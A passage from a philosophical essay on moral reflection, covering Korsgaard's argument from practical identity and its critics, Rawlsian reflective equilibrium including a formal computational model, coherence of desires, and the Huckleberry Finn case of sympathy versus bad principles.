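In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams applied reflection to the values of a society. He contrasted ethics with science, where he thought investigators could come to agree because they were all finding out how the world is. Korsgaard gives the example of rational creatures from Jupiter who hear colours instead of seeing them. They could not use our concept of green, but they might share our concept of a wavelength. A theory of wavelengths would explain why seeing colours is a way of learning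 about the world. Williams did not expect any such theory to vindicate our ethical concepts.

He still thought people could have ethical knowledge. This knowledge depends on what he called thick concepts, such as *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*, which both describe an act and imply something about whether to do it. An act is cowardly only if fear had something to do with it, so someone can apply the word correctly or incorrectly. Korsgaard discusses a knight who says that refusing a duel would dishonour him, and he may be right, given how people in his world use the word "dishonour".

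Suppose the knight then gets to know a society without duels and begins to wonder whether his own way of life is good. He may lose confidence in honour and stop using the concept. He would then lose his knowledge that refusing a duel was dishonourable by giving up the concept it relied on, without discovering that he had been wrong. Williams thought reflection could destroy ethical knowledge in this way. Korsgaard's modern example is the concept of femininity. If someone says that aggressiveness isn't feminine, people who have rejected the ideal say "Let's not talk that way" rather than argue that aggressiveness is feminine.

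Williams compared a society's values to a place where people live, and suggested judging them by whether human beings flourish there. Korsgaard offers some signs that a society's values fail this test, such as girls passionately wishing they had been born boys, or people often killing themselves because they feel worthless. Evolutionary debunking arguments concern a different question, whether a value's origin makes it likely to be mistaken.

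Korsgaard objects that Williams attributes too little reflection to the original practice. Someone who calls an act dishonourable is already taking a view about what to do, so when the knight gives up honour, he may be correcting that view, not just abandoning the practice. The difference matters to anyone reconsidering her upbringing. If Harriet's father taught her that it is soft to help a rival, and she has stopped thinking in those terms, she may want to say that he was wrong. On Williams's account, she can say that people who live by that idea live badly, but not that her father was mistaken about who was soft.

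His test also doesn't help the lawyer decide what to do. A society in which lawyers respect wills is probably a good place to live, but she can believe this and still think that the will she is handling would do only harm.

### From stepping back to the value of humanity

Korsgaard's own argument starts from the moment when someone notices a desire and wonders whether to act on it. It runs roughly as follows:

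1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. Someone who asks this needs a reason, because the presence of the desire no longer settles what she will do.
3. The desire gives her a reason if she can endorse acting on it, which means willing the principle of acting on it as a law for herself.
4. Which principles she can will as laws depends on her practical identity, the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
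5. So she must value herself under some description, or she would have no reasons and could not act.
6. She needs a practical identity because she is a human being, a reflective animal, and not because of any particular role.
7. So if her roles give her reasons, she must value her own humanity.
8. If she values her own humanity, she must value everyone else's too.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on the lectures, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything instead of just watching. In Harriet's meeting, at least, watching would not be neutral, because if she merely observes her malice, the presentation goes ahead and she has kept quiet. Nagel also asks why the self must decide on the basis of reasons, which are general. In *Reply*, Korsgaard (1996) answers that a person has to distinguish between causing an action herself and having some desire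 in her cause her body to move. Korsgaard thinks a person does this by acting on a principle she regards as her own.

The third premise comes from Immanuel Kant. He argued that a free will must act on some law but can't take that law from anything outside itself, including its own desires. He required only that the law have the form of a law. Korsgaard illustrates this with an example from Plato. I may keep my own weapon because I want it, and I may refuse to return yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone, but I may not refuse to return yours because I want it. The third principle has the same purpose as the first and the same act as the second, so it must be bad because of how its act and purpose fit together.

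Korsgaard admits that this doesn't yet give us morality. Someone's law might be to act on whatever she wants at the moment, to serve her own interests over her whole life, or to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to. Which law she adopts depends on how she thinks of herself, so the argument needs the idea of practical identity. People have many such identities, as parents, friends, believers or members of a profession. Each identity gives them reasons and obliges them not to do what it forbids. For example, a psychiatrist who thinks of herself as one will not repeat what her patients tell her.

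Many of these roles are accidents of birth or circumstance, and people can give them up. Korsgaard therefore looks for an identity that nobody can give up. She considers communitarians, who argue against liberals that people need particular ties to families and traditions. Someone who argues this is making a claim about what all human beings need, not just members of his own community, and he thinks it matters that they get it. Korsgaard says the same of anyone who understands why she needs a practical identity at all. Unless it matters what human beings do, none of her roles can give her reasons. If she is right, the regress that troubled Frankfurt ends, because reflection reaches an identity that a person can't reject while still acting for reasons.

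The step from needing an identity to valuing humanity (premises 6 and 7) is doubtful. I need oxygen to value anything, but I don't have to value oxygen for its own sake. A mother who feeds her child might say that the child's hunger is her reason, and would be whether or not human beings in general needed roles. Korsgaard can agree with some of this, since she says only that part of the force of our reasons comes from the value of humanity. But if the rest comes from elsewhere, the mother could doubt that humanity is valuable and still have a reason to feed her child.

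Korsgaard acknowledges a difficulty with the last step, which is that consistency requires me to admit that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me, but not to treat your needs as reasons for me. So she argues that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. If someone calls my name, I can walk on, but then I am ignoring them. If I am tormenting a stranger who asks how I would like it if someone did that to me, I realise that I would resent it and think that my tormentor ought to stop. An egoist could say that this shows only how easily people give in to pressure. Korsgaard replies that I can't hear the stranger's words as mere noise, so I have already acknowledged the stranger as a person like me.

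That seems true, but it may not be enough. A sadist understands his victim's pleas, and might lose interest if he didn't. Harriet's malice also depends on seeing her colleague as a person who can be humiliated. So someone can acknowledge another person as a person without taking her suffering as a reason to stop.

### Whether stepping back makes desires alien

Several philosophers sympathetic to Korsgaard, including Matthew Boyle and Kyla Ebels-Duggan, object to her picture of stepping back from a desire. According to Pendlebury's *The Kantian's Desire* (2025), they complain that the picture makes desires look like brute forces unconnected to the person's reason, so it is hard to see why a desire should count even as a candidate for being a reason. The problem applies to ordinary desires as much as malicious ones. If Harriet wants tea, and wanting it is just something that happens to her,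 it is unclear why the desire should bear on what she decides to drink.

The critics say that a rational creature's desires are already exercises of reason, something like judgements that a thing is worth having. Pendlebury thinks this is unnecessary. He argues that desires can come from outside reason and still be relevant to it, if reason is a capacity for taking them into account.

He finds this idea in Kant, who held that every finite rational being necessarily has her own happiness as an end. Pendlebury reads happiness here as the systematic satisfaction of a person's inclinations, and he calls it a big end "with little ends in it". Good and bad people both choose little ends that fit together over the whole of their lives, but a good person also requires them to be morally permissible.

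Harriet considers both her wish for tea and her malice because satisfying either would be part of her happiness. She might then find that indulging the malice is incompatible with keeping her job. Even if it were compatible, she would have to reject it if morality forbade it. This explains how someone can take a desire seriously as a proposal without first judging that its object is good.

Pendlebury doubts that Korsgaard can use Kant's answer, because Korsgaard denies that the will has happiness, or anything else, as a built-in end. She thinks such an end would make the will unfree. For her, the will is essentially a capacity for self-determination, and that doesn't explain why it should consider inclinations at all. Practical identity doesn't obviously help. A woman's identity as a Quaker may determine which desires she should reject, but it doesn't explain why she should consider her desires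 in the first place.

The most promising repair that Pendlebury finds draws on Korsgaard's later work, where she says that our inclinations direct us towards what is good for us. If the will were partly a capacity to secure what is good for the agent, the agent's desires would naturally be relevant to it. Korsgaard doesn't say that the will is partly such a capacity. If she adopted this view, her argument would lose some of its original simplicity, because she could no longer derive a person's reasons from self-determination alone.

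### The Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, another commentator on Korsgaard's lectures, imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he would rather not, he steels himself and does it, because he couldn't respect himself otherwise. He isn't a wanton, because he has stepped back from his reluctance and rejected it after consulting his practical identity. If that is how people come to have obligations, he seems to be obliged to do the hideous thing.

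Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, because he endorses them. But she thinks he also has a deeper obligation to give up the role, which he would discover if he went on reflecting. He would have to ask why it matters that he is strong and honourable. He would find that it matters only if his humanity does, and that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing other people's. *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends her along similar lines, arguing that Cohen overlooks how far immoral action depends on inadequate reflection.

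This reply works only if the final steps of Korsgaard's argument do, and the Mafioso is likely to resist them. He might say that strength matters because weakness is contemptible, and that he sees nothing further to ask. Korsgaard could say that he has stopped too early. But if he has considered the question and still finds nothing to doubt, she has to appeal to the value of humanity to show that he is mistaken, so she can't also use his mistake as evidence for that value. Sharon Street, who shares the view that reasons depend on an agent's own standpoint, accepts that a fully coherent agent could value cruelty.

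Even if the Mafioso comes to value humanity, that doesn't settle what he should do. In a note to the lectures, Korsgaard says that a more fundamental identity does not always override a less fundamental one, and that she has given no account of how to resolve conflicts between them. So on her view he could have a moral obligation to spare his victim and a conflicting obligation under the code, and no general rule would give the moral one priority. Most people who think he has a reason to stop think it is more decisive than her view allows.

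Cohen also doubted Korsgaard's claim that an obligation always takes the form of a reaction against a threatened loss of identity. In a passage that the blogger Downing quotes, Cohen called this "a huge exaggeration". He would feel bad if he gave nothing to people dying far away, but he would still be himself, and might even think his selfishness typical of him. Cohen seems right about many ordinary wrongs. If Harriet keeps quiet and her colleague loses the client, Harriet may have acted against a strong reason without any threat to her identity.

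Moland (2008), in *Commitments of a Divided Self*, raises a related worry about motivation. Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning, and who first looks for an impartial principle that permits him to choose his wife. Williams thought this man had "one thought too many". Korsgaard can say that being her husband already gives him a reason to save her. Moland objects that if the threat of losing himself is what obliges him, saving his wife to avoid that loss is no better a motive than impartiality. Korsgaard could reply that his identity explains why his wife's danger is a reason for him, and that he need think only of her when he acts. That is a fair reply about motives, but it leaves open whether his identity gives him the reason or whether he would have one simply because he loves her.

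### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard is a constitutivist, meaning that she tries to derive the standards that bind us from what it is to be an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues that this cannot work. He imagines a "shmagent", a creature that is very like an agent but doesn't care about whatever is supposed to be essential to agency. If Korsgaard told it that it can't count as acting unless it gives itself laws and holds itself together as a single self, it might answer that it is happy not to act and will go on doing what it already does.

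Chess illustrates Enoch's point. The rules and aims of the game determine what I must do to play it, but they give me no reason to play it instead of a similar game with different rules. Likewise, he says, the standards built into agency give us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents. If we need that reason first, not all reasons can come from the nature of agency.

Constitutivists usually reply that agency isn't optional in the way chess is. I can stop playing chess and then consider whether to start again, but considering what to do is part of being an agent, so I can't stop being an agent and then consider whether to resume. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent is already an agent, because they are looking for reasons and deciding what to do in light of them.

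But being unable to leave a game doesn't obviously give me a reason to play it well. Enoch returned to the dispute in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), where he compared his challenge with scepticism about knowledge. A sceptic can use our own standards of evidence to argue that our beliefs fail to meet them, and pointing out that she has used the standards she is attacking doesn't answer her. Similarly, someone can use the ordinary demand for reasons to argue that the constitutivist has not met it.

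*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies instead that constitutivism doesn't require a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be one. This is plausible as a point about logic. A man may have had no reason to become a father and still have a reason to feed his son. But the son's hunger helps to explain that reason, and the constitutivist has to explain how the nature of agency alone could give agents authoritative reasons.

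How well these replies work depends on what Korsgaard thinks being an agent requires. If it requires only the ability to ask what to do and act on an answer, it is hard to avoid being one, and Enoch's question is much weaker. But the Mafioso is an agent in that sense. If being an agent also requires valuing humanity, Korsgaard can say that he has failed as an agent, but he can reasonably ask why that sort of failure should trouble him. Harriet has to decide whether to mention the error, and to look for reasons as she does, but it does not follow that her colleague's suffering has to be one of them.

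## Reflective equilibrium between judgements and principles

Korsgaard tried to derive the value of other people from what it is to be an agent. Most moral philosophers are less ambitious. They start with judgements that people already make about right and wrong, look for principles that would explain them, and revise one or the other when the two conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Harriet, for example, may be sure that it is wrong to let a stranger get hurt for one's own amusement. She could look for a principle that explains why, then ask what it implies about keeping quiet while her colleague presents the faulty slides.

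### From rules of inference to moral principles

Reflective equilibrium goes back to Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which asks what justifies our rules of inference. Goodman answered that we justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and an inference by showing that it fits the rules we accept. When a rule and an inference clash, we change whichever we are less willing to keep.

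Goodman thought we justify rules and inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. Suppose I learn that one piece of copper conducts electricity, and I expect other pieces to do so too. I might be following the rule that whatever is true of one member of a group is probably true of the rest. But as Goodman points out, if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men are, so I need a narrower rule. A gambler may have to give up an inference instead. After six blacks in a row he feels certain that red is due, but he also accepts that each spin is independent of the last, and he would rather give up the hunch than the rule. Goodman admitted that this kind of justification is circular, but he thought the circle was harmless because agreement between rules and inferences was the only justification either could have.

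John Rawls applied the idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. He began with considered judgements rather than every moral opinion a person has. People make considered judgements when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly. For example, they should be calm and reasonably well informed, and they should not stand to gain from the answer. If Harriet thinks in the middle of a meeting that her colleague deserves to be humiliated, that isn't a considered judgement. Considered judgements can be about particular cases or very general matters.

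Rawls also discarded judgements that a person makes hesitantly. Joseph Raz seems right to object that we will probably reject such judgements during reflection anyway, so there is no need to exclude them beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels some faint appeal in equality and liberty. If he has to leave those feelings out because he is unsure of them, he loses the judgements most likely to change his mind.

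Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's judgements and principles agree, for the method of reaching that state, and for the theory that reaching the state by this method justifies the person's beliefs. A skilled hypnotist might put someone into the state without any reflection. Someone else might follow the method all her life and never reach it, and Rawls doubted that anyone could examine every principle she ought to consider. A person could also use the method to find out what she thinks while denying that it shows any of her beliefs to be true. Most objections to reflective equilibrium are objections to the theory of justification.

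### Giovanni and the suit

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer imagined a man walking past a drowning child whom only he can save, at the cost of getting his suit muddy. Harman (2015), in *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics*, describes how Singer used the judgement that this man must save the child to support a general principle about preventing bad things. Carlsmith sets out the resulting problem as three claims, each of which seems right when considered alone:

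1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
2. Someone may buy an expensive suit even if the same money, given to charity, would save a child far away.
3. Nothing that matters morally separates the two situations.

Suppose Giovanni believes all three and then notices that they are inconsistent. He starts with Singer's principle, roughly that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable importance ought to do so. This explains why he would have to wade into the pond, but it also implies that it would be wrong to buy the suit. So he asks how much he trusts his judgement that buying it is permissible. He made that judgement when he wanted a new suit, and all he can find in its favour is that everyone he knows buys suits. He therefore gives up the judgement to fit the principle.

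Then he notices that the principle requires him to keep paying to save children until the next donation would cost him something as important as a child's life. He couldn't fly to his sister's wedding, because the fare might save someone. To check that he isn't just favouring himself, he imagines a stranger in the same position, and he still thinks the stranger may go. So this time he revises the principle to fit his judgement. He now thinks people must prevent serious harm only until their sacrifices add up to a substantial share of what they have.

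The weaker principle also has a consequence he can't accept. A woman who had already given away her share could walk past the pond and let the child drown. Giovanni is more certain that this would be wrong than he is of any principle he has considered, so he adds a separate duty to rescue people in emergencies that one meets in person. But then there is a morally significant difference between the pond and the suit, so he has to give up the third claim. He also has to reconsider the second, which he rejected because of a principle he no longer holds. He concludes that he may buy the suit only after he has given his share.

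Giovanni's judgements and principles now agree, at least about the cases he has thought of. But if he had been less sure about the wedding, he would probably have kept Singer's principle and never looked for a difference between the pond and the suit.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person has found principles that fit her initial judgements, after making only minor corrections to those judgements. In a wide one, she has also considered rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other subjects, and been willing to revise any of her judgements in response. Rawls and Norman Daniels thought that moral philosophy should aim for the wide kind. Giovanni has done more than make minor corrections, but he has considered only a few principles, and he has no theory of why it should matter whether one meets an emergency in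 person.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person's judgements may change as she reaches reflective equilibrium. Catherine Elgin thinks that initial judgements have a presumption in their favour, so we need a reason to give them up. Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and ends up with moral beliefs that have little connection to those she started with. These views are closer than they seem, because Elgin agrees that new considerations can overturn old judgements. On either view, Harriet could give up most of what her upbringing taught her.

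Background theories can be about almost anything that bears on the principles, such as economics, psychology or what a person is. Singer has argued, for instance, that we react strongly to killing someone with our hands because our ancestors often faced situations like that, and weakly to killing someone by switching a trolley onto another track because nobody could do so until recently. He thinks that difference has no moral importance. If something similar explains why Giovanni reacts so strongly to a child he can see, he may have to reconsider his separate duty of rescue.

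Daniels added that background theories should have some support of their own. Suppose a man judges that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts the principle that everyone should have enough. He then claims further support from two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. Together these imply that nobody should be very badly off. But if he believes the theory about responsibility only because of his original judgement, he has counted that judgement twice. If he believed it because of arguments about causation and free will, the principle would have gained some independent support.

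DePaul thought this requirement unnecessary, because somebody who made up background beliefs to suit his moral judgements wouldn't be following the method. This is true of deliberate cheating, but people can also find a theory convincing because they like its conclusions, without noticing. Daniels was also worried about principles that fit someone's judgements by accident, as a generalisation in science can fit all the observations so far without being a law. DePaul suggested testing such principles on more cases. That should help, but more cases won't reveal a bias that affects a person's judgement in every case.

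### A formal model

Critics have often complained that terms like "equilibrium" and "coherence" are too vague to tell us what the method involves. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) respond with a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. It represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. An agent's commitments, *C*, are the sentences she accepts, and her theory, *T*, is a set of principles from the same list. Her theory must be consistent. Her commitments may contradict one another indirectly, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation.

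The model scores her position on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- Account, *A*, measures how well the theory matches her commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or doesn't imply it, and falls by less if the theory implies something she hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity, *S*, is higher when a theory has few principles and many consequences.
- Faithfulness, *F*, falls when she abandons any of her initial commitments, *C*₀. She can add new ones without penalty.

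These often conflict, since a theory that explains every commitment may need a lot of principles. The model therefore takes a weighted sum, where the weights α add up to 1:

$$Z(C,T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A A(C,T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C \mid C_0)$$

The agent first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest total. Then she holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest total. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. The total never goes down and the number of possible positions is finite, so the process always ends.

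One of the paper's examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. The agent first accepts 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is inconsistent because 2 rules out 4. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. By the paper's formulas, a theory consisting only of sentence 1 scores about 0.98, and one consisting only of sentence 2 scores about 0.94, so she adopts sentence 1 as her theory. She then accepts everything it implies, including the negation of 2. This raises her score to just under 1, and another round of adjustment changes nothing.

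Sentence 2 resembles Giovanni's judgement that he may buy the suit, which he gave up because a principle that explained his other judgements ruled it out. In the model, keeping sentence 2 would lower account by exactly as much as dropping it lowers faithfulness, and she drops it because she gives account more weight. If she had given faithfulness more weight, she would have kept sentence 2 at that step and remained inconsistent. Beisbart and colleagues conclude that it is premature to argue about whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative before anyone has specified the weights.

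They also ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of cases it ended at a position with the highest possible score, and in three-quarters of those the theory implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. So the method can work as its defenders describe, at least for small sets of sentences. But the basic model treats all commitments as equally firm, whereas Giovanni was much surer about the pond than about the suit. It also covers only narrow equilibrium, although its authors suggest ways to add background theories. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later study of the model and three variants, concludes that the choice between them should depend on the context in which they are used.

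### Whether different starting points converge

In another of the paper's examples, an agent's initial commitments fit two theories equally well. She adopts one by chance, and her final beliefs depend on which one it is. Later simulations with the same model tested how common this is, using thousands of randomly generated sets of arguments. An equilibrium counts as full if it has the highest possible score and its theory exactly matches the commitments. Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, about three-quarters led to only one. Two agents with different starting points agreed much less often. When each could reach only one full equilibrium, they reached the same one in about a quarter of cases.

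Reflection still brought the agents closer together. At the start, 7% of the pairs had compatible commitments, while 31% of the pairs of results were compatible. In further simulations that used every possible starting point, a typical set of arguments had 870 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, but only 22 equilibria that they could reach. However, for every sentence on the list, some agents ended up accepting it and others denying it.

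These results count against the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify any set of beliefs, but they do not show how far real people would converge. The simulated agents start from random commitments and never talk to one another, while real people share much of their upbringing and can argue. However, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model to study whole communities and found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a few equilibria, even though every agent was guaranteed to reach one. So if Harriet and her colleague both reflected carefully and still disagreed about what they owed each other, their disagreement would not show that either had reflected badly.

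### Coherence among groundless judgements

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given any reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral judgement shows how credible it is. If it doesn't, making the judgements fit together may only leave them coherent but false, as a novel can be. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath support the objection with the example of a man who judges that we are morally required to kill people at random. He could believe this while calm, well informed and disinterested, so it would pass Rawls's test for a considered judgement.

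Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process, in which we learn more about our judgements and often change them. This is a good answer for most people, because someone who has tested his views against many principles and arguments usually has a better claim to be believed than someone who never has. But it doesn't help much with the believer in random killing. If he is certain enough, he will reject every principle that conflicts with his judgement and keep the rest.

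Defenders of the method also say that we can't exclude the judgement of someone who believes in random killing at the start without relying on a moral standard, which reflection is meant to assess. They compare him to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches absurd conclusions while apparently following scientific procedure, and nobody blames the procedure for those conclusions. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the scientist has to explain fossils, which exist whatever he believes, whereas the believer in random killing has only his own judgements to explain. Facts about psychology or biology might raise problems for his view, but they won't by themselves show that killing is wrong.

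So coherence can probably strengthen judgements that already have some credibility, but it can't give credibility to judgements that have none. Scanlon seems willing to accept this, since he says we can agree that someone has carried out the method conscientiously and still deny that he is justified in accepting the principles he arrived at. This saves the method by giving up the strongest version of the theory of justification, on which reaching equilibrium is enough to justify the principles. It also means Harriet can't establish that her upbringing gave her good values just by showing that they fit together.

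### Several equilibria for one person

One person can also reach different equilibria. Giovanni could have ended up with either Singer's demanding principle or his own milder one, depending on whether he trusted his judgement about the wedding. He might change his mind next year without learning any new facts. Critics say a method like this can't establish what we should believe. The equilibrium someone reaches may even depend on the order in which they consider cases, since experiments have found order effects in the judgements of professional philosophers.

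Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect the result, and he set the question aside, writing that the method was "a kind of psychology" that didn't presuppose objective moral truths. David Lewis was also unconcerned. Baumberger and Brun quote him as saying that philosophers' common task is to find out "what equilibria there are that can withstand examination".

Scanlon gives more practical advice about disagreements between people, and it works just as well for one person. He suggests going back to the point where the two lines of reflection diverged and asking which decision was better. Giovanni would reconsider the wedding, and might realise that he had pictured it vividly and the child hardly at all, which would be a reason to trust the judgement less. If he finds nothing wrong with either route, Scanlon would say that both views may be justified.

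If there is a fact about whether Giovanni may fly to the wedding, at least one of his two possible equilibria is mistaken about it. He shouldn't be very confident in the one he happens to reach, since either would look right to him once he reached it. If there is no such fact, he has two acceptable ways to live and will have to choose between them on some other basis.

### Whether the method is empty

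Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can answer almost every criticism by including it among the things to reflect on. If Singer shows that evolution distorts some of our judgements, they can add his theory to the background theories and revise the judgements. Singer concluded that the method was "close to vacuous". Raz said that it just returns us to ordinary philosophical argument about which theories and methods are better, and so isn't a method of moral philosophy.

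Scanlon thinks the charge is largely correct but less damaging than it seems. The method requires us to weigh judgements and principles of every level of generality against one another, so we may not declare in advance that some class of judgements is justified on another basis, or leave out any class of considered judgements. Many philosophers have wanted to do one or the other. Brandt, for example, wanted to test desires by a kind of cognitive psychotherapy rather than by their fit with moral judgements.

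This shows that the method has some content, but not that it has enough to guide someone in Giovanni's position. He already knew he could revise either his judgement about the wedding or Singer's principle, and he wanted to know which. The formal model gives an answer only after someone has chosen the weights, and Beisbart and colleagues concede that if the choice is left to each agent, the method may seem quite arbitrary. The method would still be useful, because before Giovanni used it he believed three things that couldn't all be true, and it forces people to notice what their judgements commit them to.

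### When the things to balance are desires

Giovanni had to give up one of his claims because they were inconsistent. A person with conflicting desires isn't under the same pressure to give one up. If Harriet wants to spend Saturday at the sea and also wants to spend it with her father in town, she can't do both, but neither desire is mistaken. Whichever she chooses, she can reasonably go on wanting the other. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that discovering a conflict between two beliefs tends to weaken one of them, whereas a desire that isn't acted on may survive as regret.

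As Kirwin observes, if you like vanilla ice cream and I like peanut-butter-cup, it would be strange to insist that one of us is wrong. It would be just as strange to tell someone who likes both that she needs a principle to reconcile the two preferences.

The same doubt arises about moral judgements for anyone who thinks there are no moral truths. Scientists prefer a simple curve through their data because they think simple theories are a better guide to the truth. Carlsmith asks why such a person should try to fit a curve to their moral intuitions at all, when they could just do whatever seems right in each case.

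Part of Carlsmith's answer is that consistency limits what anyone can do, whether or not they care about it. Giovanni can't both buy the suit and not buy it, nor can he follow policies of always giving everyone equal consideration and of being especially helpful to his friends. But this excludes only strictly impossible combinations of actions or policies. People can still want both, and they can still be incoherent in many of the usual senses, such as treating similar cases differently.

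It also does not rule out intransitive preferences. Suppose Harriet prefers a holiday by the sea to one in the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea. She could choose this way for years. Some people want to be coherent, and one might say that Harriet should sort out her preferences because she wants this too. Carlsmith objects that coherence would then be only one of many things she wants. If she had to give up something she loved to become coherent, a general wish for coherence would probably not outweigh it.

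A more common argument is that somebody could exploit her. If she has a ticket to the sea, she will pay a little to exchange it for the city, a little more to exchange that for the mountains, and a little more to get back to the sea. She ends up with her original ticket and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump. Carlsmith used to like the argument more than he does now. Harriet could foresee the trades, pick one holiday and stick to it. People also rarely meet anyone who offers such a series of trades.

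He also argues that Harriet can't become coherent without overriding one of her preferences. If she keeps her ticket to the sea, she overrides her preference for the city. If she stops at the city, she overrides her preference for the mountains, and so on. She may care about each of these preferences more than the cost of the exchanges. The money pump gives her some reason to change, but no reason to give up one preference rather than another.

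Intransitive preferences cause more trouble when someone combines them with other plausible rules. Carlsmith imagines a person who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives her an even chance of oranges or grapes. Suppose her rule is to choose a lottery if she can match each of its prizes with a worse prize in the other. She should then choose the first lottery, because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But she should also choose the second, because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears. She can't choose both, so she must give up either the rule or one of her preferences. Carlsmith expects many problems like this if someone tries to plan her whole life around intransitive preferences.

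The pressure to make our desires coherent therefore comes mostly from having to act and plan, and it is weaker and more local than the pressure on beliefs. Harriet has to decide what to do on Saturday, but she doesn't have to stop wanting to see her father. Her values are more like Giovanni's claims, because to value something is to judge it worth wanting. If she judged that nobody's suffering was worth wanting and that her colleague's was, she would have to revise one of those judgements. Her malice involves no such judgement, so she could bring all her judgements and principles into agreement, conclude that she must mention the error, and still want her colleague to fail.

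## How far reflection can be trusted

Harriet feels malice, thinks about what to do, and concludes that she should mention the error. Her feeling is at fault, and reflection corrects it. But someone can reflect and reach a terrible conclusion while their feelings incline them to do the right thing. If this happens often, approving of a motive on reflection is weak evidence that one should act on it. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using an example from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884).

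### Huck, Himmler and Edwards

Huck, a white boy from the slave state of Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they get close to free territory, Huck realises with horror that he is helping Jim escape. He decides to paddle ashore and report him, and immediately feels happier. As Huck sets off, Jim calls out that Huck is his only friend. Two men hunting runaway slaves then ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Back on the raft, he feels wretched because he thinks he was too weak to do right.

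Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He uses "sympathy" for any fellow feeling, such as pity for someone in pain, but not for a judgement about what one ought to do. He uses "bad morality" only to mean one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he doesn't claim he could prove his own is better.

Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck thinks that Miss Watson never did him any harm, that he could have told somebody about Jim, and that Jim's plan to steal his own children would rob a man Huck has never met. But when Jim calls him a friend, Huck feels sick and paddles more slowly, without considering what friends owe each other.

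Most of the theories discussed so far give the wrong answer if we apply them to Huck as he is. He judges that he ought to report Jim, so on Watson's account his sympathy moves him against his values, as an addict's craving does. If a motive gives someone a reason only when he endorses it on reflection, Huck's actual reflection gives him no reason to protect Jim. Korsgaard would presumably say of Huck what she says of the Mafioso, that he hasn't reflected far enough.

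Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for carrying out mass killings and still remaining decent. Bennett thinks Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it on principle. He cites Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a division in Himmler's mind. If Bennett is right, Himmler and Huck both thought it was weak to give in to sympathy, but only Himmler had the willpower to do what he thought right.

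Holton argues in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that Bennett misread Himmler. Earlier in the same speech, Himmler said that decency was owed only to people of German blood and that it would be a crime to worry about anyone else. His stomach pains began long before the killings. He discussed them with his fiancée in 1928 and blamed them on the strain of constantly disciplining himself. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for the people he murdered.

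On Holton's account, Himmler's feelings already agreed with his principles, so he had no sympathy to override. This makes the example more worrying for anyone who hopes that feelings will correct bad principles, because sympathy would at least have given him some warning.

Bennett's third example is a clearer case. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, believed that sinners deserve to suffer forever. He argued that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. He also thought that people in heaven would feel no pity for the damned, and would enjoy heaven more for seeing them suffer. Edwards was a gifted philosopher who had thought carefully about this. He could have looked for a conflict between his principles and his feelings without finding one.

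### Whether Huck was responding to a reason

Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as a feeling that happens to make him do the right thing. Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks it may have been more intelligent than that. She argues that someone deserves moral praise for a right action if she did it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not she knows that those reasons make it right. Knowing or believing that the action is right isn't enough. In one of her examples, Ron, an extremist, wants to kill Tamara but refrains because he thinks it wrong to kill fellow Jews, though not wrong to kill people in general. He does the right thing because he thinks it is right, but he deserves no praise, since Tamara's being Jewish isn't what makes killing her wrong.

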